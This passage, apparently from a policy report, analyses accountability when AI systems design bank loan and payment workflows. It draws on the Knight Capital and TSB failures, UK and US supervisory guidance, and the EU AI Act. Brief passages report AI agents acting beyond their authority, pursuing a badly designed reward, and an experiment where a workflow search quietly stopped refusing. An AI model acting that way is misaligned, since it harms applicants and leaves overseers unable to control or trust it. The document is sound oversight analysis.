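Suppose a fault in one payment costs $5,000, a reviewer finds 80% of faults and a check costs $30. If 10% of payments are faulty, each check is worth $400. If AI cuts the rate to 0.5%, a check is worth $20, less than it costs, and the company would save money by stopping the checks. But a fault in the workflow's design affects every payment that follows it. If it affects 200 payments, the loss is $1 million, and checking the design is worth $4,000 even at the lower fault rate. On these invented figures, a company that stops reviewing individual payments should keep reviewing designs. The reviewer's incentive may still be weak, because she spends the time and the beneficiaries bear most of the loss.

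### When approval is a design decision

Santamarina's condition, that reviewers can explain every step, is a good start, but a reviewer could meet it by memorising the AI's explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two further conditions for real human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons. Tracing requires that behaviour to lead back to someone who understood it and could influence it. At the trust company, tracking would require the workflow to be different if the reviewers had different reasons.

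Before seeing the proposal, the trust officer would therefore write down the steps she expected and the outcomes that the workflow must prevent, such as a large payment that leaves too little for Leo. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is one of the few methods that research has found to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Her list would also give her a way to notice a missing step, which reading the proposal alone would not.

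Then she would note what each step in the proposal protects, where the requirement comes from and what could go wrong without it. If she couldn't find a reason for a step, she would investigate it or take it out. She would also ask for at least one workflow with a different structure and record why she rejected it, because she can't show that she chose a design if she saw only one. The compliance analyst would do all this separately, and the two would compare notes afterwards.

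Next, they would test the workflow on old requests, including some the company had refused, and on invented ones like Ruth's monthly $9,000. Their approval would apply to one version of the workflow and list the other workflows allowed to call it. Any later change to the steps or to that list would need a new decision.

At 20 minutes a step, reading a 25-step workflow this way would take each reviewer more than eight hours, not counting testing. A trust company can spare the time once or twice a year, but not for a workflow that changes every night.

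The reviewers would also need an easy way to say no. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and an amendment takes three meetings, reviewers will tend to approve procedures even when they need changes.

The company can test how reliable those approvals are by occasionally planting a fault in a proposal, as Wiles and her colleagues did in their documents. For example, it might remove the step that considers the other beneficiaries and see whether either reviewer objects. If both sign, the company should recheck the other workflows they have approved.

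## Knight Capital and TSB: who answered when automated systems failed

In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's automated trading system disrupted the American stock market. In 2018, faults in a new banking system at TSB, a British bank, affected its customers. Regulators established in detail what had gone wrong and fined both firms. People had designed both systems, and neither case involved AI. But both firms had reviews, sign-offs and staff monitoring the systems, much as a bank that used AI to design its workflows would.

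### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the router's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

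The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on August 1. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

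A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, but there were none for the router.

On August 1, the seven servers worked correctly, but the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

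Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the screen they were using didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well.

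An automatic limit would have worked better than human monitoring. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router within the first second. The Bank of England has been exploring such controls for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

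### What the market access rule required

Knight was already under a duty to have such a limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to exchanges to:

- maintain controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits;
- keep a written description of those controls;
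- review at least once a year whether they work;
- have its chief executive certify every year that they comply with the rule.

Knight's compliance staff had assessed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

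Later reviews repeated the mistake. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. He didn't notice the difference, and a report to him signed by eight senior employees contained a similar error.

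Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm, so it added little to Knight's financial incentive to be careful.

The SEC charged only Knight. Its order doesn't name the technician who missed the server or whoever moved the counter in 2005, and it didn't charge the chief executive, although his certificate was defective. Knight broke the rule by lacking adequate controls, a violation the SEC dated from July 2011, more than a year before the router failed. Knight would have committed the same violation if an AI system had written the new code and installed it on only seven of the eight servers.

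### TSB's move to a new platform

In the British case, an outside supplier did most of the design. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still used Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, and TSB decided to move to a new British version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would design, build, test and run it. They relied on 85 subcontractors.

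TSB switched over on the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform failed. People who could not use online or mobile banking overloaded the phone lines, and others queued in branches where the computers were failing too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, describes the effects in its *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank. Within a year, TSB had received 225,492 complaints about the migration and paid £32.7 million in redress. It took until December 2018 to return to normal because it had no practical way of going back to the Lloyds platform.

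TSB had limited its ability to check what its supplier, SABIS, was building by never requiring it to hand over the design documents. TSB instead accepted configuration documents for the platform, which could not show whether SABIS had built the infrastructure to the original design, and later stopped insisting on the full set of those. This made testing more important, but the tests ran late. As a result, stages that should have run in sequence overlapped, and the last of them finished the day before TSB decided to go ahead.

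Around the end of February 2018, TSB cut back a test of how its data centres would handle customer demand in their intended configuration. TSB did not take the decision to the committee that should have reviewed it, because it considered the change purely technical. The FCA found that the full test would probably have revealed a fault that later kept customers out of online and mobile banking. Cutting back a test is a workflow design decision, and TSB made this one without identifying the risks the test guarded against.

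The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, fined it £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the total of £48.65 million included a 30% discount because TSB had agreed to settle. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) cites breaches of two of its fundamental rules, including the one that requires due skill, care and diligence. TSB could not defend itself by pointing out that SABIS had built the platform, because relying too heavily on SABIS was a large part of what it had done wrong.

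### One named manager

British regulators can also hold an individual responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank assigns each important area of its business to a named senior manager, whom the regulators must approve. A statement of responsibilities lists what that manager answers for. The manager must take reasonable steps to ensure the area complies with the regulators' requirements.

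Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's technology. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to him, his responsibilities included designing and managing the migration and overseeing the relationship with the supplier, SABIS. He was also the named owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank. Before joining TSB, he had run SABIS's Spanish company, where he began designing the migration proposal.

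On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. It had not finished testing, but wrote of the remaining tests that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The letter also reported that three of the four most critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready, but SABIS did not attach their statements, most of which had caveats. SABIS completed the remaining tests on 17 April, and Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. His own statement for the board had one paragraph on SABIS, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board had a 972-page memorandum when it made its decision, but it did not have the letter.

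The PRA concluded that he had relied too much on the letter. It also criticised him for failing to have SABIS formally reassessed after the first services on the new platform ran into trouble. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled.

When a breach occurs in a manager's area, the manager is liable only if the regulator proves that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had first legislated to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement in 2016. The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job, but he settled, so no tribunal tested that conclusion. Although the burden of proof is on the regulator, a manager who keeps no record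 of what they checked will find it hard to answer the accusation.

The notice is particularly relevant to workflow design because Abarca both helped design the migration and oversaw the supplier. The PRA fined him for his oversight of the supplier, and it might have reached the same result if he had played no part in the design.

### Reasonable steps when the designer is an AI system

Suppose a British bank lets an AI system design its loan workflow, and the head of consumer lending is the senior manager who answers for it. The regulators can't fine the AI system. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA's board, cites the Law Commission's view that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. But the regulators can still hold the bank and the manager responsible, as they did after TSB's migration, when they fined the bank and its manager, not SABIS,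 over how they had supervised the supplier.

The PRA's criticisms would apply to an AI designer with few changes. The right-hand column below is an inference from this one settled case.

| What went wrong in the oversight of SABIS | What a manager would do with an AI designer |
|---|---|
| Abarca relied on a letter that partly expressed expectations | Read the results of finished tests, not the model's assurance that the workflow complies |
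| He did not ask for an update after the last tests | Approve only the exact version that passed |
| TSB did not reassess SABIS after early services had problems | Reassess the designer after a faulty workflow or a change of model |
| He did not verify that SABIS had critically assessed its subcontractors' assurances | Find out which outside models, tools and data the workflow uses, and who tested them |
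| He treated contracts that met the rules as sufficient | Check what the designer does, not only what its instructions permit |

An AI system's assurance should also count for less than a supplier's letter. An executive who signs a misleading letter risks a lawsuit, a lost contract or a ruined career, and so has some reason to be careful, whereas a model faces no comparable risk. The bank could try to recover its losses from the company that sold the model, but the head of consumer lending could not pass on the duty, because the PRA says senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

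More paperwork would not necessarily help. TSB's migration failed even though the bank had the usual three lines of defence and its outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the project. An AI designer could produce hundreds of pages of justification in minutes. A manager would do better to ask for the few documents that could show the workflow isn't ready, such as a list of the tests it failed or nobody ran.

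### What UK authorities said in 2026

The FCA's board had asked Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His review, published in July 2026, concluded that the existing framework was sound and that the FCA should adapt it, not replace it. No firm that contributed argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability, but firms wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps.

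Mills grades uses of AI by the role left to people. The person can be an operator using a tool, a collaborator, someone who decides after receiving the AI's recommendation, an approver of actions the AI has prepared, or an observer who monitors an AI acting within set limits. He found that the regime works well for the first three roles, becomes more complicated for approvers and comes under real pressure for observers, whose accountability is clear on paper but hard to exercise. It is also hard to prove that an observer had meaningful control. He warns that a regulator could see a bad outcome but be unable to identify who was responsible in practice.

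His scale describes how AI does the work, but it also fits the design of workflows. A committee that approves each proposed change to the loan workflow is an approver. If an AI system changes the workflow every night to pursue an objective, the head of consumer lending is an observer, the role in which Mills expects the regime to have the most difficulty.

Mills therefore recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps. He also wants firms to keep testing AI systems after launch and to have controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected limits. The FCA's leadership decides whether to adopt these recommendations. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expected the regime to stay as it was, with clarification for autonomous AI. When the review appeared, the FCA said that relying on that regime and on the Consumer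 Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, was critical to keeping pace with AI.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the regulators, had criticised them in January for a wait-and-see approach to AI, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presented the review alongside that criticism. In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision and its work with firms that test AI. Such examples can show managers what the regulator likes, but they leave more room for argument than a rule does.

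Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also questioned whether putting a person into each process is the right safeguard. They suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). The board has since consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, addressed to senior managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

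Knight and TSB both support the officials' doubts about human checks. People at Knight watched the position grow but could not stop it, and TSB's executives approved each part of a platform that then failed. This fits the experiments in which reviewers missed errors on the page in front of them. But neither case supports relying on accountability alone. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate under a rule written for this risk, and the firm still had no automatic limit. Accountability helps only if it leads managers to install such controls before something goes wrong.

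Mills makes a good argument that personal accountability can do this. If only the firm pays, it may treat a fine as one more cost of growing quickly, whereas a manager who could lose part of a year's income has a reason to slow things down. Abarca's fine was tiny beside TSB's but substantial for one person. But he already worked under the regime during the migration, and he still did not question the letter.

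### Human designers and their limits

Both regulators cared about who controlled the system and how well they supervised it. This weakens the argument that a human has to design a bank's workflows so that somebody can answer for them. Managers can answer for someone else's design, as Abarca had to, if they have the knowledge and authority to reject it.

Human design did not prevent either failure. Knight's engineers left dangerous code in place for nine years, and TSB's managers removed the test that would probably have caught their problem. Such lapses are not unusual in the industry. According to the CFA Institute post, a 2025 FCA review of algorithmic trading firms still found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing.

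AI might have avoided some of these mistakes. An automated installer would probably have copied the code to all eight servers, and an agent reading Knight's internal emails could have warned staff more than an hour before trading began. But an agent with permission to repair the router might also have removed the good code, which was Knight's worst mistake, and done it sooner than Knight's staff did. We can't tell from two failures whether people or AI systems design better workflows, especially when both are famous because they went so badly.

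### Where the comparison breaks down

TSB worked on its migration for more than two years and made one final decision to proceed. Abarca could have asked for a second letter and delayed the migration by a week. If an AI system changes a workflow every night, reasonable steps would mostly have to be limits, automatic tests and rules about which changes need a person's approval, and the manager would answer for those.

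Both failures were obvious, and investigators worked backwards from them. Knight lost more than $10 million a minute, and TSB's customers were locked out of their accounts. But if an AI designing a loan workflow removes the step that sends contradictory payslips to a loan officer, applicants like Maria Ortiz receive refusals that look ordinary. Nobody opens an investigation, so penalties after the event can't do much about the harm.

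An investigator can also question a human supplier. SABIS's staff could explain what they had meant by "comfortable", and they would have faced consequences for lying. If an AI had designed the workflow, investigators would need to check its stated reasons independently, and the vendor might have replaced the model by the time they asked.

The greatest difficulty is proving fault. Knight and TSB neglected familiar precautions. The SEC observed that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's failure, and any experienced technology manager would have known to ask whether a supplier had finished its tests. No comparable body of practice exists for supervising an AI system that redesigns workflows, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a manager had done too little, and even a conscientious manager could not be sure what was enough. If the head of consumer lending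 took every precaution that seemed reasonable at the time and the workflow still refused Ortiz for a bad reason, the bank might have to compensate her, but no individual would be liable.

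## US bank supervision in 2026: guidance that leaves agents out, and a framework for examiners

For 15 years, American banks had a fairly settled idea of how much care was enough when using quantitative models, such as a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default. In April 2026, the federal bank supervisors replaced the guidance behind that idea and left AI agents out of the new version. In November, one of them gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of agents, but the framework places no duties on the banks. A bank that lets AI design its loan workflow therefore has very few requirements to follow beyond the general law.

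### What supervisors expected from 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

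The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The main safeguard is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. Validators were to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with what later happened. Supervisors also expected a bank to:

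- give each model an owner, who was accountable for its use and performance;
- keep an inventory of its models, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation;
- validate material changes before using them, and review every model at least once a year;
- control the code, so that only approved parties could alter it and every change left a record;
- avoid relying on a model's developer as the only source for judging its quality.

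These expectations would suit an AI-designed workflow well. The last, for example, would stop validators from accepting an AI designer's explanation of its own steps without checking it.

### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* limits the word "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic, rule-based software that doesn't rely on such theories.

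The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring, clear accountability and model inventories, but mostly describes them as good practice. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

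Only accountability and the basic inventory remain from the five expectations listed above. The new text drops the yearly review, the separate inventory entries for variations and the warning about relying on a model's developer. It no longer calls for validating material changes before use, and only lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when a bank validates. It also doesn't address who may alter a model's code. A bank would particularly want the rules on changes and code for a workflow that rewrites itself, but the new text omits them even for ordinary models.

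The best-known change, made in a footnote, excludes generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote also leaves each bank to work out its own controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the exclusion among the key changes, along with the narrower definition of a model.

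Together, the exclusions leave out nearly all of the loan workflow. The credit agent is excluded as agentic AI, and the script that orders the steps and stops loans above $25,000 is probably excluded as rule-based software. If one step calculates a conventional credit score, that score is a model, and validators might spend weeks on it. But they would have no guidance on the arrangement that determines how much the score counts, even though Han found that rearranging agents can change the verdict.

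### Why estimates are easier to check than actions

If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default, and validators can check that against the number who do. An agent that sends a refusal letter or freezes an account leaves no estimate to compare with the outcome. Validators have to find out what the agent was allowed to access or change, whether anyone could reverse its action, and what other agents did as a result. American Banker points out that the 2011 guidance governed individual models with named owners, but agents work in networks, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

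A system that designs workflows is harder still, because it keeps producing new things to validate. Suppose validators test the designer by reviewing 100 of its workflows and find 98 of them sound. If the bank then adopts a new workflow every week, and faults occur independently, the chance that all of them are sound for a whole year is

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35.

The bank would have about a two-in-three chance of running at least one faulty workflow that year, even though the designer passed its test with a score of 98%.

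Later outcomes also reveal too little about a version that is used for only a week. At a hypothetical bank with 30,000 applications a year, each weekly version would handle about 577. If the bank approves half of them and 3% of those borrowers default, each version produces about nine defaults, most of them long after the bank has replaced that version. A version that raised defaults by a third would add only three, which chance alone could produce.

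### The November framework

The OCC published its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal supervisors have used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean artificial intelligence since an executive order that autumn. The term doesn't imply superhuman abilities.

The framework is for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it and that none of it is enforceable. Examiners also aren't meant to treat SI as a separate category of risk. This makes sense, since an agent that wrongly refuses loans creates familiar compliance and credit problems. Still, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, recommends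 the framework to banks as a guide to what examiners may consider.

It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The last column below applies them to the hypothetical loan workflow.

| Pillar | What it covers | In the loan workflow, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Whether the credit agent may refuse a loan or only recommend refusal |
| Risk | The consequences if it is wrong | Whether a refused applicant can get the decision reversed |
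| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | The stop for loans above $25,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named owner, and someone who watches the refusal rate |
| Resilience | How the bank detects a failure, contains it and carries on | A way to restore the last approved version |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Tests, case records and internal audit |

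The OCC suggests that a bank classify its uses of SI by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much power to act has passed from people to the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

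This is a better test for agents than the complexity of their mathematics, but it could give the wrong answer for a workflow designer. An AI system that writes workflows never handles an application or moves money, so a bank might classify it as a drafting tool. But if its drafts go live without approval, it has more power than any of the agents it directs. The OCC's principle refers to the failure or misuse of an agent, so examiners must decide how it applies to a system that determines what other agents do.

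The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Knight Capital's staff watched their unwanted position grow for 45 minutes, but they would not have counted as humans on the loop because they lacked the practical ability to intervene.

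### The loan workflow at four degrees of delegation

The following is analysis, not the OCC's own reading of its framework.

If people design the workflow with AI help, the AI that looks for missing branches resembles the drafting tool in the OCC's example. The credit agent deserves more attention, because it can refuse Maria Ortiz's $12,000 loan without a person approving the decision. An examiner might look for someone who monitors refusals of small loans and can stop the agent.

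If AI proposes changes and a committee approves them, a human is in the loop for the design but not for Ortiz's refusal. The bank could truthfully tell an examiner that a person approves everything its lending AI designs, even though no one reviews the refusals. An examiner would need to ask separately about control of the design and control of each decision. The OCC's two definitions work for both, as long as the bank specifies whether it is describing the design or the individual decisions.

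When AI redesigns the workflow continually, people can at best be on the loop. They need to be able to see what has changed, stop further redesign and restore an approved version, and someone must be on duty to do this when new versions go live. IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) argues that since people can't review every action, they should design and enforce the limits within which agents work. IBM sells AI systems, but Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. When redesign is continual, the argument supports delegation only if the redesigning system can't alter those limits.

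If AI writes a workflow for each case, a person would have to either approve every workflow before use, which would remove the speed the bank wanted, or monitor totals such as the share of applicants refused. Totals would not show that Ortiz's workflow lacked a check that the next applicant's had. The OCC suggests that uses with serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight. An examiner who followed this suggestion would probably want the bank to set most of the steps in advance, and might reasonably ask why every applicant needs a different workflow.

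### What the inventory would list

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring. This is simple at the first two degrees of delegation, where the bank lists the loan workflow, its agents, the current version and the manager responsible for it.

If the workflow changes every week, the bank could keep one entry or add 52 a year. A single entry for "consumer loan workflow, updated weekly" would not help an examiner find out which version refused Ortiz in March. Under the 2011 guidance, each version that needed its own validation would have had its own entry. The OCC's framework is organised around "use cases", and consumer lending could be one use case however many workflows the bank goes through, so a bank might conclude that one assessment covers them all.

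A better inventory would have one entry for the AI designer, listing its model, instructions, objective, limits and owner. That entry would link to a register of every workflow the designer produced, with the dates each was in use and the applications it handled.

If the designer created a new workflow for every case, the register would gain 30,000 single-use workflows a year. It would then be a case archive, and the inventory would mainly describe the designer and the steps and tools it may use. Under the stricter test that American Banker proposes, the bank must be able to name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". Because some of these agents might exist for only a minute, the practical answer is to make the designer's owner accountable for all of them.

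### When a change is material

In Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document a system's purpose and reassess its risks before deployment and after a material change. Neither component includes a threshold for what counts as material. If every rewrite counts, redesigning a workflow weekly means 52 assessments a year, and designing a new one for each applicant means one assessment per applicant. If no rewrite counts, the AI can redesign the whole workflow without another assessment.

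The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Raising the approval threshold from $25,000 to $250,000 adds one zero but sends far fewer loans to the loan officer, while 80 new lines listing an applicant's documents may change no decisions.

Running the same past applications through the old and new versions would be more informative. Suppose the bank calls a change material if it alters more than 2% of decisions. Each weekly rewrite alters 1%, chosen at random, so none of them qualifies. After n rewrites, however, the share of yes-or-no decisions that differ from those of the original is

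(1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 2,

which reaches about a third after a year. The bank should therefore compare each version with the one that people last approved, not with last week's. On these figures, the third rewrite would already require a new assessment.

Even this comparison could miss the kind of problem seen in the AFlow safety experiment, where the search never deleted a rule but the workflow stopped refusing. If few applicants have contradictory payslips, a version that no longer refers them to a loan officer might stay under the 2% limit. Some changes should count as material even when they stay under that limit, including any change to who approves a loan, which applicants reach a person, the reasons given in refusal letters or which records the bank keeps.

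When every case has its own workflow, the bank has no earlier version to compare it with. It would have to look for material changes in the designer instead, such as a new model, new instructions or wider limits. These would include updates by the model's vendor, which can also change verdicts.

The OCC recognises that these systems change often. It suggests a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the rate of change and to its reliance on continuously updated models, but does not say whether this means more checks or lighter ones. A bank could also define in advance which changes need no new assessment, as European AI law and American medical-device rules allow in some cases.

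### A framework that AI helped to write

According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the framework with help from SI, and the content was then "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". So a supervisor used the arrangement that banks are considering, in which AI does some of the drafting and a person approves the result.

The risk was low by the OCC's own test. The AI couldn't inspect or penalise a bank, and anyone can read the finished text and object to it. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, so a named official answers for it.

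But the framework affects what examiners look for, so preparing it is a kind of workflow design. If the AI's draft had left out a risk, the human reviewer would have had to notice the omission, and reviewers tend to be worse at noticing omissions than at correcting what is on the page. The footnote doesn't identify the reviewer, the AI system or the parts it drafted. If a bank described its loan workflow this briefly, an examiner would probably ask for more detail.

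### State supervisors, attorneys general and brokers

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. For smaller banks, this guide may matter more than the April guidance, which generally doesn't apply to banks below $30 billion and wouldn't cover their agents even if it did. A small bank is likely to buy its loan workflow from a vendor, so a list of documents to ask for could be especially useful.

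The same month, a group of attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, a contrast Pape (2026) draws in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

Brokers have a different regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which included a section on AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. A badly designed reward could also lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, which is the risk closest to that of a workflow designer with the wrong objective. The report creates no new duties, but brokers already have binding ones,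 such as the market access rule that Knight Capital broke.

### Flexible guidance or binding duties

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and adapt examinations to each bank's risks. A critic of the guidance in American Banker concedes that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models had created uncertainty and slowed thoughtful deployment.

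The pace of AI development is another argument for flexibility. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that AI is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. The history of workflow design supports this view. Claude Code's dynamic workflows came less than two years after Meta Agent Search, and a detailed rule based on the earlier system would have fitted the later one badly.

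Stanley emphasises that banks also remain responsible for matters the guidance does not cover. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have tools for ensuring these systems operate safely. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and have not required specific practices.

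The objection in American Banker is that the supervisors removed a framework that didn't fit without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its agents, and can still act against unsafe practices. The bank may therefore find out what was enough only after something has gone wrong. A British senior manager would face much the same uncertainty. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

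Nonbinding guidance also weakens a bank's validators, because effective challenge depends on influence. Before 2026, a validator who wanted to hold back a changed credit model could point out that supervisors expected validation first. If a validator now wants to hold back a new loan workflow, the head of consumer lending can reply that no supervisor requires the delay.

The framework relies on examiners' judgment, and examiners need enough time to use it. Five weeks before the framework appeared, Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). An examiner can quickly check whether a committee approved a workflow, but needs much longer to find out whether the committee understood it or what 52 later versions changed.

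Financial incentives may partly substitute for rules. American Banker notes that vendors often cap their liability at 12 months of fees and that insurers can now exclude generative AI from standard policies, so a bank may have to pay for a failure itself. This gives banks a good reason to prevent expensive failures but a much weaker reason to prevent wrongful refusals, because applicants like Ortiz bear most of the harm from those.

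The case for flexibility is convincing for testing methods, which will keep changing, but less so for accountability and records. Duties to name one person responsible for each AI workflow designer and to keep every version of a workflow that handled a customer's application would not go out of date when the technology changed. The OCC's framework already includes owners and inventories, but only as things a bank may have. Making the two duties binding would not ensure good workflows, as Knight's signed certificate shows, but it would let an examiner find out which workflow refused Ortiz and whom to ask about it.

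## Rules that approve changes in advance: the EU AI Act and US medical device plans

The European Union has made duties like these binding, although they don't apply to lenders yet. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict requirements on AI systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. It also lets a firm settle in advance which changes to such a system will need no new assessment. American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices, but there a regulator reviews the planned changes first. Both offer a possible compromise for workflow design, in which people approve a range of designs and an AI system chooses from that range.

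### A lender under the AI Act

Suppose the hypothetical bank also lends in Spain, and Maria Ortiz applies there. Its loan workflow would be a high-risk AI system because the Act's Annex III lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, as National Law Review notes. Splitting the decision among four agents probably wouldn't change that. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines also cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

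The bank's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, according to the definitions in *Article 3* as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A bank that builds its own loan workflow is therefore both provider and deployer, while one that buys the workflow is at first only the deployer.

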